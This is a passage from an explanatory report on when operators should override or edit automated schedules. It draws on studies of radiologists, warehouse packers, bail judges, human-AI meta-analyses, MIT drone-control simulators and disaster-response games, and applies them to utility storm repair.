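Of these habits, taking the quickest scan first slowed doctors the most. The two rows on similar scans help separate the effect of the new order from the effort of choosing it. Doctors read the second of two similar scans slightly faster when chance put them together. Reading a similar scan took about 6 percent longer when the doctor had gone looking for it than when chance had supplied it. The order was the same in both cases, so the extra time must come from making the change. Ibanez told Quartz that searching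 the queue takes more time than people realize, though the study did not establish that searching caused the delay.

On a three-minute scan, 6 percent is about 11 seconds, which matters to someone who reads scans all day. But a dispatcher might spend 30 seconds finding a change that saves a crew 20 minutes of driving. The time spent choosing is therefore a reason to keep operators from reordering many short, similar tasks, but a weak reason to forbid an occasional large change.

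The appendix gives little evidence that reordering sped up later work, for instance by clearing easy scans out of the way. A doctor's earlier departures from the order had no effect on current speed, and when a doctor chose the quickest scan first, the next one took about 3 percent longer than usual.

Experience reduced the loss from reordering but also made doctors reorder more. Torres (2017), in *We are all terrible at managing our own time, scientists prove*, reported from the earlier version that doctors' likelihood of reordering rose by 18.4 percent with each year at the company. In the model used for the table, 10,000 more scans cut the loss by only about 0.3 percentage points, and in the earlier version even the most experienced doctors still lost time. A supervisor who lets senior staff choose the order of routine work may therefore get more reordering without a gain in speed.

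The study has two limits as evidence about overrides in general. It measures reading speed, so a doctor who spent a few seconds moving an urgent scan forward would be counted as losing time. Its method also picks out changes prompted by the contents of the queue, which are mostly made for convenience, so it provides little evidence about a doctor who reorders because a surgeon has just called. There is strong evidence, though, that reordering for convenience slows reading. Doctors lost time even compared with a first-come, first-served rule, which does not try to find an efficient order.

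### When pay and habit decide the order

Pay, like convenience, can distort the order in which people do tasks. WVU Today (2023), a university news service, describes a study of radiologists by Saman Lagzi, Bernardo Quiroga and colleagues. The radiologists worked from home, picked scans from a shared pool, and were paid according to the number and type they read. They tended to start with scans that paid well for the effort required, even when higher-priority scans were waiting.

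Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* describes data on more than 2.1 million scans from 62 hospitals between 2014 and 2017, read by 115 radiologists. Hospitals had marked each scan as hyperacute, stat, expedited or routine, from most to least urgent. Low-priority scans that paid well had shorter turnaround times, mainly because radiologists picked them up sooner. When more of these scans were available, higher-priority scans took longer and were more likely to be late.

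Expedited scans had the largest share of delays. These scans are urgent for the hospital rather than the patient, for example because a patient is waiting to go home and someone else needs the bed. The radiologists did not neglect patients in medical danger, but they drifted from the priorities when the stakes were not obvious. A storm dispatcher might likewise always put the hospital first but handle easier jobs before the pumping station, even when the station has higher priority.

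Quiroga suggests limiting radiologists' choice of scans only when that choice does harm. The software would hide some well-paid routine scans when they are far from their deadlines and expedited scans are close to theirs, and radiologists would choose from the rest. The study did not test this. Better-calibrated pay would address the cause, but Quiroga considered it too costly.

Habit can also slow care inside an emergency department. Some physicians usually order several imaging tests at once, while others order one and wait for the result before deciding on the next. Using records from two large U.S. departments, Jameson and Huckman (2025) compared patients by which type of physician they happened to get. Patients whose physician ordered tests in batches had more scans, waited longer for a decision on where to go next and stayed longer. The extra scans accounted for much of the added stay.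 The result shows that a person's usual way of sequencing work can delay patients even where everyone has reason to hurry, although these physicians were not overriding software.

### Packers, merchants and case managers

Field experiments give a more direct test because they change the rules for some cases and not for others. Warehouse workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, receive instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and in what order to pack the items. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and that this made packing slower on average.

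Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons workers deviate from an algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker uses information the algorithm lacks to find a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker dislikes the instruction, cannot carry it out exactly, or chooses not to. For example, a packing arrangement may require every item to be turned at a precise angle, so a worker with a moving line of orders takes a larger box instead.

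They used a machine-learning model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm to adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. Among the packages the model had singled out, workers moved 23.8 percent to a larger box under the new version, compared with 29.5 percent under the old one, and average packing time was 4.5 percent lower.

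The gain came without forbidding any overrides, which suggests treating a common override as a fault report. If storm operators keep separating two jobs that the scheduler puts together, the drive between them may be harder than the map shows, and correcting the map would save the operators from repeating the edit. The experiment did not compare workers who could override with workers who could not, so it does not show how much the informed overrides were worth.

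A chain of car-parts stores used a software tool to recommend which products each store should stock, and its merchants could override the recommendations. For each of about 4,400 products, the chain randomly chose 15 percent of its 2,815 stores to follow the tool and kept the merchants' decisions in the rest. On average, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent, but merchants raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining ones.

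This is probably because the tool had little sales history for a growing product, while merchants could draw on what they heard from suppliers and customers. For an older product, the sales history already contained most of what the merchants knew. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research on forecasts at a large retailer, describes a similar pattern. Managers improved the forecasts when they overrode them selectively because past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, and made them worse when they responded to pressure from others or to badly designed incentives.

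A power company has few records of repairs after a type of storm it has rarely seen. If its scheduler estimates repair times from years of wind damage, an operator who has spoken to crews during the first ice storm has information that is missing from the records. The records may contain it by the tenth ice storm.

Human assignment can also beat an algorithm. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that randomly selected some analysts to get their cases from an algorithm, while the others got theirs from managers. The algorithm's assignments reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Managers were probably using their discretion to give each case to the analyst best suited to it. The experiment also randomly varied whether a case came with a suggested completion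 date, which raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. An agency could get both benefits by letting managers assign the cases and software set the dates.

Experts can have private information that an algorithm lacks, but they may not usually have it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who make bail decisions and can override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of those judges chose no better than at random. The other 10 percent at least matched the algorithm. A court with thousands of decisions per judge may be able to identify which judges override well. A utility whose operators each make a few dozen overrides in a storm season probably cannot do the same, so it has more to gain from choosing which decisions can be overridden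 than from choosing which operators can override them.

### What experiments on people and AI show together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the software's output, much as an operator does with a proposed task list.

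On average, people working with automated systems did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. An improvement over a company's old manual process therefore doesn't show that the new process needs a person.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI alone did better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks in which the software was right 73 percent of the time:

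| Task | People alone | Software alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. In the earlier calculation, these people's impressions would have a higher r. An operator may well be better than the scheduler at telling whether a site is safe and worse at putting 200 tickets in order, so a designer should compare the operator with the scheduler for each kind of decision.

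Dividing the work in advance, so that the person and the software each handle what they do best, looks like a promising alternative, but only three of the experiments tried it. In those three, the combination outperformed the better of the person alone and the software alone by 0.22 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. Letting operators override some decisions but not others is a division of this kind, so the direct evidence for it is still limited.

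The experiments differ so much that their average poorly predicts what would happen in any particular control room. Most involved tasks such as classifying an image, where no crew was waiting for the answer. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025; revised August 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and identifies a possible reason for the poor results. A typical study gave people about 30 tasks in one session and never told them whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers provided such feedback in any condition.

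When people had an explanation but no feedback, people and software together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both, the combination did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty range included a small loss. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. Still, people can't learn when to overrule software without finding out how earlier overrides turned out, and a storm operator usually sees only the results of the list the crews followed.

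### What ordinary work cannot show about emergencies

Conditions in shops and reading rooms change little from day to day. In a disaster, sensors fail, roads close and crews get stuck, so an automated scheduler is more likely to lack information it needs. Results from these settings therefore probably understate the value of informed overrides during disasters.

Noise in operators' judgments also increases under stress. At San Bruno, two control-room operators believed different pipelines had broken, and only one was correct. Studies of people doing familiar work at their own pace cannot show whether information or noise grows faster under stress. Simulated search missions and ambulance dispatch records provide better evidence.

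The stakes also differ. A packer who picks the wrong box wastes some cardboard and a few seconds, and the car-parts chain could average its losses over thousands of products, but a single override in a gas emergency may determine whether a street burns. Moving one repair can also change the arrival time of every later crew, while moving one scan has little effect on the others. The sources of bad overrides, such as convenience, pay and outside pressure, very likely carry over to emergencies, but the percentages do not.

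### A sorting for the control room

The table applies the private-information test to the decisions in a power emergency and adds two from faster settings.

| Treatment | Decisions | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave open | Correct a damage ticket, add a fault that a crew has reported, mark a road or crew as unavailable, hold a crew back from a dangerous site | The operator usually has a fact that the scheduler lacks |
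| Leave open with a stated reason | Move a job up or down, lock a crew to a job, keep a section disconnected that the scheduler would reconnect | The change may rest on a new fact or on habit |
| Close during the emergency | Group similar jobs for convenience, take quick jobs first, change the objective function's weights, delay automatic load shedding or the braking of a train | The operator is unlikely to add information, or has no time to use it |

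A useful reason for an override includes a fact, its source and the time, such as "generator failed, hospital engineer, 2:10 p.m." A colleague can then check the change and cancel it if the generator restarts. "This crew always does that area" may be a sensible reason, but only if the crew knows something about the area that the software ignores. A call from the mayor can be information about a pumping station or pressure to favor the mayor's own street, and writing down the reason makes it easier to tell which.

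Giving a reason takes time, but only when the operator changes a list. If a few seconds matter, the operator can send the crew first and record the reason while the crew is driving. The experiments described here did not test whether asking for reasons improves overrides, but it plausibly helps and takes little effort. A form with 12 boxes, however, would probably discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

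Few decisions should be closed to operator override, because schedulers are brittle. Even operators who aren't allowed to put quick jobs first need a way to stop the scheduler and dispatch by hand if its lists stop making sense. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a European utility may also have to justify each decision it closes to override, so it might do better to let operators override the doubtful ones if they give a reason.

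The company should change how it sorts decisions as the evidence changes. When the scheduler is new or the company has rarely faced the hazard, more decisions belong in the open groups, as they did for the merchants' growing products. If operators keep giving the same valid reason for an override, the company can make the software account for it so that they no longer need to step in. The company can also decide on some exceptions to closed decisions before an emergency, as U.S. gas companies can for valves on a hospital's only supply line.

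## How operators should edit a schedule

An operator who is allowed to move a job also needs a way to tell the scheduler to move it. If a hospital needs its power back by 4 p.m., the operator can request that in several ways, which differ in how much they let the software decide.

| Form of edit | What the operator enters | What the software works out |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a goal | "Repair the hospital's line by 4 p.m." | Which crew goes, and how the other jobs fit around it |
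| Assigning by hand | "Crew 7 goes to the hospital's line next" | The rest of the list |
| Changing the weights | "A hospital counts as 6,000 customers" | A new order for every job |
| Asking "what if" | Any of these, as a trial | A new list that the operator can accept or discard |

The evidence favors setting goals for most edits, although few experiments compare one form directly with another.

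### Setting goals and leaving local repairs to the software

Researchers at MIT built OPS-USERS, a simulator in which one operator supervises four unmanned vehicles: two search aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles look for moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. According to *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012), the operator decides which tasks belong in the plan, and the software decides which vehicle does each task and when. The operator also identifies every target and approves every weapon launch. In both military search and storm repair, a few vehicles have to cover scattered tasks while new tasks keep arriving, though the two differ greatly in other ways.

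The vehicles divide the tasks by auction. Each one calculates how much a task would add to its plan's score and bids that amount. The highest bidder gets the task, and the bidding repeats until no two vehicles claim the same one. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this takes less than a second. The vehicles can also swap tasks without asking the operator, even if they lose contact with the control station.

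An invented storm example shows why software can handle such local schedule repairs. Crew 1 is 10 minutes from job A and 20 from job B. Crew 2 is 15 minutes from A and 10 from B. The scheduler sends crew 1 to A and crew 2 to B, for a total of 20 minutes' driving. Then a road closes, and crew 1 would need 40 minutes to reach A. If the crews swap jobs, the total is 35 minutes instead of 50. Both jobs stay in the plan, so the operator's decision about what to repair still holds. Waiting for approval would delay the crews and probably add no information.

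The operator should step in if the swap depends on a fact the software lacks, for example that only crew 1 carries the transformer job A needs. The best edit is to enter that fact, because the software can then use it in every later swap. Locking crew 1 to job A works just as well at first, but the lock stays in place even after another truck picks up a spare transformer.

The MIT software needed the most help with goals because each vehicle planned its search only four waypoints ahead. Planning was limited this way because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. An aircraft could keep searching nearby while a more promising area farther away went unsearched. The operator could add a search task there, with a priority and a time window, and the vehicles would then bid for it.

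### What the best operators added

Cummings and colleagues trained 31 people for about half an hour, then gave each person three 10-minute missions. The software offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. A comparison screen showed the current plan, the proposed plan and a working copy that the operator could change.

Only nine of the 31 participants consistently followed the instruction to evaluate new plans when prompted. These nine changed about 30 percent of the plans. The researchers compared them with one operator who flew 27 missions and never added a search task. That operator accepted every plan, usually within half a second.

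| Measure | The nine operators compared with the obedient one |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, but no significant difference with a new plan every 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every prompting rate |
| Tracking of found targets | No measurable gain |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference |

The operators helped with the tasks that required judgment about where and when to look. Tracking depends on fast calculation, and the software already kept track of targets 79 to 99 percent of the time. The final task followed fixed rules, since the armed aircraft shadowed a hostile target until the operator approved the launch. In a storm, an operator might similarly help most by sending an assessment crew to a neighborhood that is quiet because its phones are down, and least by recalculating driving routes.

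The nine operators were also the best performers in the experiment, and the comparison leaves out the other 22. If those 22 had matched the obedient operator, the average gain across all 31 would have been at most about 9 percent in area and 15 percent in targets. If they had done worse, the average gain would have been smaller, or even a loss. The published figures therefore show what capable and cooperative operators can add, and a control room should not expect the same gains from its whole staff.

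The obedient operator used as the baseline never added a search task, so the gains combine the effects of changing the software's proposals and adding new search tasks. The new tasks may well account for most of the improvement, since they directly address the software's short-sightedness, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A designer with a limited budget might do better to build a quick way of adding a goal than an elaborate screen for rearranging proposals.

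### How often to offer a new plan

A scheduler that recalculates every few seconds can produce new plans faster than anyone can judge them. In the MIT simulator, the software could generate a plan every 10 seconds, but the researchers withheld most of them. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that frequent replanning raised operators' workload and lowered performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and rapidly made their own new plans also worked harder, and their vehicles accomplished less.

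Frequent reviews take up the operator's time. In a 10-minute mission, a prompt every 30 seconds means 20 reviews, while a prompt every 120 seconds means 5. If each review took 10 seconds, a hypothetical figure, the operator would spend a third of the mission on reviews in the first case and about 8 percent in the second. Each prompt also interrupts other work, such as identifying a target, and returning to that work takes effort.

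Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, though. The nine best operators were busy for only 44 percent of the mission on average, yet they searched less ground with a prompt every 30 seconds than with one every 120 seconds. The obedient operator, who spent almost no time on reviews, also covered more ground as the interval between prompts grew. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the vehicles searched when they had no other tasks, and that less frequent replanning left more time for searching because new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next plan. This explanation is tentative because the interval's overall effect on the area searched was not statistically significant. If it is right, some of the extra searching was possible only because other tasks started later.

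Letting operators choose how often they were prompted did not solve the problem. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 operators a dial to set the time between prompts, from 1 to 360 seconds, or to stop the prompts by switching to manual. Each operator flew three 15-minute missions, starting with the dial at 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

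Operators moved the dial in 54 of the 87 missions but tended to stay near the starting value. The median of their average settings was 30 seconds when the dial started at 30, 45 seconds when it started at 45, and 93 seconds when it started at 120. They found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the dial started at 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45.

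It is not clear why the 30-second start did so badly. The starting value made no significant difference to how often operators opened the comparison screen, and the average interval they chose did not correlate with performance. The alerts may have distracted them, or a hectic first few minutes may have set them back. The dial kept their workload about the same whatever the starting value, which is a reason to provide a dial. But a control room should choose the default carefully and test it before a storm, because many operators will probably keep it.

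Intervals of 30 or 120 seconds are far too short for repair jobs that last hours, but there too a slightly better plan is often not worth an interruption. If a new list would cut 500 minutes of driving by 1 percent, it would save 5 minutes, and some crews might have to turn around. An operator who is talking a crew through work near a live wire should not have to stop for that. But a new report of a failed hospital generator should reach the operator at once, so designers should set separate rules for urgent news and small improvements.

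### Changing the weights

Changing the objective function's weights affects every job at once, so the results are hard to predict. In the earlier example, one crew had job A (1 hour, 3,000 customers) and job B (2 hours, 400 customers and a hospital). Suppose the crew also has job C, which takes 1.5 hours and restores 150 customers and a water pumping station. With no extra weight for critical sites, the scheduler orders the jobs A, B, C, and the hospital has power after 3 hours.

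To help the hospital, the operator tells the scheduler to count every critical site as 6,000 customers. Smith's ratio of weight to duration is now 3,000 for job A, 3,200 for B and 4,100 for C, so the new order is C, B, A. The hospital gets power after 3.5 hours, half an hour later than before the edit, and job A's 3,000 customers wait 4.5 hours instead of 1. If the operator had asked for job B to go first, the hospital would have had power after 2 hours.

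Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tested this kind of edit in the MIT simulator with 30 participants. One group worked with fixed weights, a second could favor one of five goals at a time, and a third could favor any combination. The goals were covering new ground, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Goals the operator chose had a weight of 1 and the others had a weight of 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of zero when not chosen. Each participant flew two 20-minute missions, and in one the orders changed every five minutes.

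The three groups did not differ significantly in area covered, targets found, time spent tracking or targets destroyed over the whole mission. Operators who could combine goals correctly answered more questions about the state of the mission than the other groups. They also rated their performance and confidence the highest, although their mission results were not significantly better. A utility that asks its operators which screen they prefer may therefore learn little about which one helps them restore power sooner.

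Operators who could choose only one goal at a time found the most new targets in the first five minutes when the orders put finding them first. But they had to keep switching goals, making an average of 28 changes per mission compared with 12 in the group that could combine goals. Three of them also destroyed a target while the orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. Three such errors would all fall in one group of ten by chance about 9 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence against the design.

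Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which six people planned aircraft missions in advance. The participants gave their highest ratings to the screen with the most control over the weights, but the plans that best met the two goals in their instructions were made on a screen without that control. Participants had also considered other factors, such as their own tolerance for risk, so the plans they made on the screen they preferred may have been worse by the official measure but better by their own. The same difficulty arises with the hospital that the scheduler gave no extra weight.

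These results give operators little reason to adjust weights during an emergency unless the goal has changed, as when the temperature falls and long outages become dangerous. In that case, moving hundreds of jobs one by one would be slow and inconsistent. A utility can instead prepare a few combinations of weights in advance, such as one for severe cold, test them on records of past storms, and let a supervisor switch between them.

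### Testing an edit before committing to it

A trial run would have exposed the mistake with the pumping station before any crew moved. The MIT comparison screen let operators test individual tasks this way. When the operator dragged a task into the working copy, the software tried to fit it in and showed how much area the new plan would cover and how many tasks of each priority it would include. If the task did not fit because of time, fuel or more important work, the software removed it from the working copy. Meanwhile, the vehicles kept following the last approved plan.

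Operators still found some results puzzling. One participant in the weights experiment complained that the software left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle. A storm scheduler should therefore give the reason when it cannot fit a job in, such as "no crew with a bucket truck before 6 p.m." It should also list the jobs an edit would delay and by how much, because a total score may not show that a hospital would wait longer.

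Eversource's scheduler takes 45 seconds to calculate a full set of three-task lists, so six what-if tests in a row would take four and a half minutes. Recalculating lists only for the crews that the edit affects should be faster. Operators don't need to test the proposals they accept unchanged, which keeps the average delay short.

The earlier invented figures for human checks suggest when testing a change is worthwhile. With 5 percent of proposals wrong, the operator changes 7.75 percent of all proposals, and more than half of those changes replace a correct proposal with a worse one. Testing each change for 45 seconds adds an average of about 0.06 minutes per proposal. If the tests stopped half of the harmful changes, which lose 10 minutes each, and none of the good ones, they would save about 0.24 minutes per proposal, four times as long as they take.

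The number of harmful changes that testing prevents is unknown, because everyone in the MIT experiments had the what-if screen. A test also relies on the same data as the original list. If nobody has entered the fact that a road is flooded, both versions will send the crew down it, so the operator should enter new facts before testing the edit.

### Assigning people and vehicles by hand

Manual assignment gives the operator the most control, but it can take a long time. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2014) measured that time with 24 participants in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*. Each participant worked with a robot and a human assistant to fetch and build eight Lego kits. In one round the software assigned all the tasks, in another the participants chose their own tasks and the software assigned the rest, and in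 a third the participants assigned everything. The software set the order of the tasks in every round.

| Who assigned the tasks | Scheduling | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |
| Participant and software | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
| Participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |

Full manual control added 347 seconds, or 63 percent, and more than four-fifths of the added time was spent deciding. Even this small job allowed 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, different assignments, because any of the three teammates could fetch each kit and either of the two people could build it. A storm operator with 27 crews and 272 tickets faces far more.

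Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to prefer shared control. Many seemed to value being part of an efficient team more than having a say in the schedule. But the participants were mostly students and young professionals in a single 90-minute session. A lineworker who has chosen the order of jobs for 20 years may feel differently.

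The participants also had no information beyond the task times the software used, so the experiment measures how much manual assignment hurts performance when the person has nothing to add. Experienced people can sometimes improve on the software's schedule. Gombolay and colleagues cite a study of aircraft carrier decks in which veteran operators, using rules of thumb, made better plans than optimization software. In storm work, an operator who knows that one crew has repaired a particular substation before can lock that crew to that job and leave every other assignment to the scheduler.

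### Letting crews turn down an assignment

Crews in the field can edit a plan too, and they often have the most recent information. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, studied this in an outdoor game on a university campus, where players rescued targets from a simulated radioactive cloud. Each target needed two players with particular roles, such as a medic and a firefighter. Software paired the players and sent them assignments by phone, and a player could reject an assignment with one tap. The software then made a new plan that did not give that player the rejected task. A coordinator at headquarters watched the whole game and could override the software by text message.

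The researchers ran three 30-minute sessions with eight players each. Players rescued 8 targets without the software and 12 and 11 in the two sessions with it. Exposure to the cloud lowered players' health, which averaged 40 out of 100 at the end of the session without the software and 91 and 72 at the end of the sessions with it.

Players rejected 11 assignments, all of which would have split up an existing pair or sent a player to a distant teammate. The proposed teammate was 86 meters away on average in the rejected assignments and 12 meters away in the accepted ones. In nine of the 11 cases, one rejection was enough to get an assignment that kept the pair together. Some of these rejections may have reflected the players' preferences more than information the software lacked, since it already took travel into account.

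The coordinator overrode the software five times. In another case, the software calculated that the cloud would cover a target before anyone could get there, but it had underestimated how fast the players could run. The coordinator sent them anyway, and they rescued the target. Most of the coordinator's other messages were about the cloud and safe routes around it. This resembles the division of work in the MIT simulator, where the software handled assignments and the person watched for what it had missed.

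One session without the software and two with it are too few to estimate its benefit, and Ramchurn and colleagues did not aim for statistical proof. Most of the players were students, and members of the research team staffed headquarters. No session required players to accept every assignment, so the sessions do not show how rejections affected the number of rescues. The researchers warn that too many rejections can leave the software with no workable plan.

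A later trial of the same game moved the editing to headquarters. In *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2016) compared an arrangement where the software sent assignments straight to the players while headquarters monitored them with a form of approval mode, where headquarters checked each plan and edited it if necessary before sending it out. From video and game records, they concluded that coordinators could usually work well with the software by inspecting and correcting its plans, and that this arrangement may be preferable when unforeseen problems arise. The first trial focused on the players and the second on headquarters, so this was not a controlled test of which arrangement rescued more targets.

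### Planning for refusals

If people often reject a certain kind of assignment, the scheduler can account for that before offering one. In an invented example, plan X is worth 10 points, but crews accept it 40 percent of the time. Plan Y is worth 8 points, and crews accept it 90 percent of the time. If crews reject either plan, the next one is worth 5 points because time has passed. Plan X then yields 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 points on average, and plan Y yields 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7. The scheduler should offer plan Y, even though plan X would be better if crews always accepted it.

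Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues (2015), in *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*, built a scheduler on this principle. It estimates how likely each team is to reject a plan and deducts points for every rejection. In 1,000 simulated runs, it beat a scheduler that made a new plan after each rejection by at least 28 points out of a possible 170. The simulated responders had randomly generated preferences, so the size of the gain may differ with real responders.

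Wu and colleagues also tested both schedulers with human players, eight per session. With the simpler scheduler, players rejected eight plans and completed 75 percent of the tasks in 19 minutes. With the new one, they rejected none and completed 80 percent in 17 minutes. The researchers say two sessions are too few to draw a statistical conclusion, but the result fits the Alibaba experiment, in which packing became faster after the company adjusted instructions that workers were likely to change.

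A scheduler that learns to avoid rejections may stop offering an awkward but urgent job if crews keep turning it down. Crews should therefore give a short reason when they reject a job, which takes one more tap. A blocked road should change the plan for every crew. "Too far" may deserve a small penalty in the next calculation. If the crew just dislikes the job, the scheduler should offer it again when it is urgent enough.

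### Editing plans made by AI agents

Two proposals from 2026 would change what operators edit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a disaster-response system in which one AI agent ranks incoming reports by severity and another assigns people and vehicles. Fixed rules cover routine assignments and determine which cases go to a person for review. An AI component can also reorganize the response, for example by adding a hazardous-materials coordinator when a second hazard appears. People still make the high-stakes decisions, but the software takes over much of the goal-setting, where the MIT operators contributed the most.

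*From Task Allocation to Risk Clearing* (2026) outlines a system closer to the MIT auction. Medics, drones and robots each offer what they can do, with a predicted time, chance of success and safety risks. A central program assigns the tasks and compares the results with the predictions to correct for participants whose forecasts are too optimistic. A medic could then influence the plan by reporting that a stairwell looks unsafe before tasks are assigned, instead of rejecting an assignment afterward.

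Both disaster scenarios are illustrations rather than trials. The MIT software planned its searches four waypoints ahead. A current AI system may set goals much better, which would leave less for an operator to add. Its mistakes may also be harder to spot, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong plan look right. A fair test would compare both ordinary operators and the best ones with software that can add its own goals.

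## What should happen when the operator does not respond

An operator can set goals for the scheduler only while at the screen, so the designer also has to decide what happens to a proposal that nobody answers. The operator may be silent because the proposal looks right, because a crew in danger is on the radio, or because the network connection has failed. The scheduler receives no response in any of these cases, so it cannot tell them apart unless the designer has built in a way to do so.

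Besides approval mode and veto mode, a designer can let the software act at once and have people review the results later. These three modes are levels 5, 6 and 7 on a ten-level scale of automation from 1978, which Cummings and Mitchell use to compare designs in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*.

| Arrangement | Operator is silent | Operator is busy | Operator is disconnected | Likelier error |
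|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval mode | The action waits | The action waits its turn, even if it is right | The action never happens unless someone else can approve it | Acting late |
| Veto mode | The action goes ahead when the time runs out | The action goes ahead unread | The action goes ahead, even if the operator pressed "stop" | Acting wrongly |
| Automatic action with later review | The action goes ahead at once | The review slips | Further actions may repeat the same mistake | Acting wrongly, perhaps many times |

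Approval mode is most likely to fail when many requests arrive together, as happened when driverless taxis' requests for confirmation piled up during a power cut in San Francisco. Veto mode keeps the work moving under the same load, but its records can be misleading, because "no objection in 30 seconds" may mean that the operator agreed or was out of the room.

An operator's silence is therefore weak evidence that a proposal is right. The operator in the earlier invented example corrects 60 percent of wrong proposals and spoils 5 percent of right ones. If 5 percent of proposals are wrong and the operator reads every one, 2.2 percent of those that pass without a veto are wrong. If the operator has time to read only one in three, the figure is 4.1 percent, not much better than the 5 percent with no operator.

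Two simple features reduce the uncertainty. A "seen" button, separate from approval, lets the operator show that they are present and considering the request. An automatic test checks the connection before a countdown starts. If either gets no reply, the scheduler can pass the request to a second operator while there is still time.

### Four aircraft and a 30-second countdown

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan tested a form of veto mode at MIT in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005). Twelve participants, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft that had to destroy up to 19 targets in 30 minutes. Each participant completed one mission with 7 unexpected changes and one with 13. Three people used each version of the software.

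| Version | What the software did | If the operator did nothing at a target |
|---|---|---|
| Text table | Listed arrival times and the next action | The aircraft circled without firing |
| Timeline | Showed the same information as colored bars | The aircraft circled without firing |
| Timeline with advice | Also warned of busy periods and suggested changes | The aircraft circled without firing |
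| Veto mode | Armed and fired after a countdown of up to 30 seconds | The aircraft fired |

Veto mode did best on several measures. Aircraft spent the least time waiting for a person, and observers rated its operators highest on their grasp of the current situation. In the busier mission, veto mode scored significantly higher than the timeline with advice, but not significantly higher than the two simpler versions. The timeline with advice did worst because its users kept trying to fix distant crowded periods and neglected what was happening now.

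The countdown also ran before each action was due, so it did not delay correct actions. A storm scheduler could do the same by showing a crew's next assignment while the crew finishes its current job.

Mitchell and colleagues also measured why aircraft waited. Operators' failure to notice that an aircraft needed them caused 63 percent of the waiting in the calmer mission and 72 percent in the busier one. Waiting while the operator dealt with another aircraft made up only 5 and 11 percent, respectively. One overloaded participant left an aircraft circling for nearly five minutes before realizing that it had stopped following the plan. If approval requests go unnoticed in the same way, a loud alert or a second recipient would save more time than a faster review screen.

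The drawback of veto mode was that some aircraft destroyed targets they should have spared. Headquarters sometimes canceled a target by sending a text message, which was marked in red and came with a sound. An aircraft in veto mode could still fire on that target if the operator did not step in. Participants destroyed eight canceled targets, seven of them in the busier mission. These errors were more common in veto mode and with the text table than in the other two versions.

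Cummings and Mitchell interpret the errors in veto mode as a sign of automation bias, since the operators seemed content to let the software fire without checking it against the latest orders. They advise against veto mode where a wrong action would have very serious consequences. The advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. People using the text table made such errors too, although they had to give the order to fire themselves. With three people per version, the differences could easily be due to chance. Overload may explain some of the errors in both groups.

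A designer could also prevent many of these errors without changing the mode. The cancellation reached the operator as a message, and the operator had to add it to the plan. If headquarters had entered it directly into the software, the aircraft would not have depended on someone reading a message in time.

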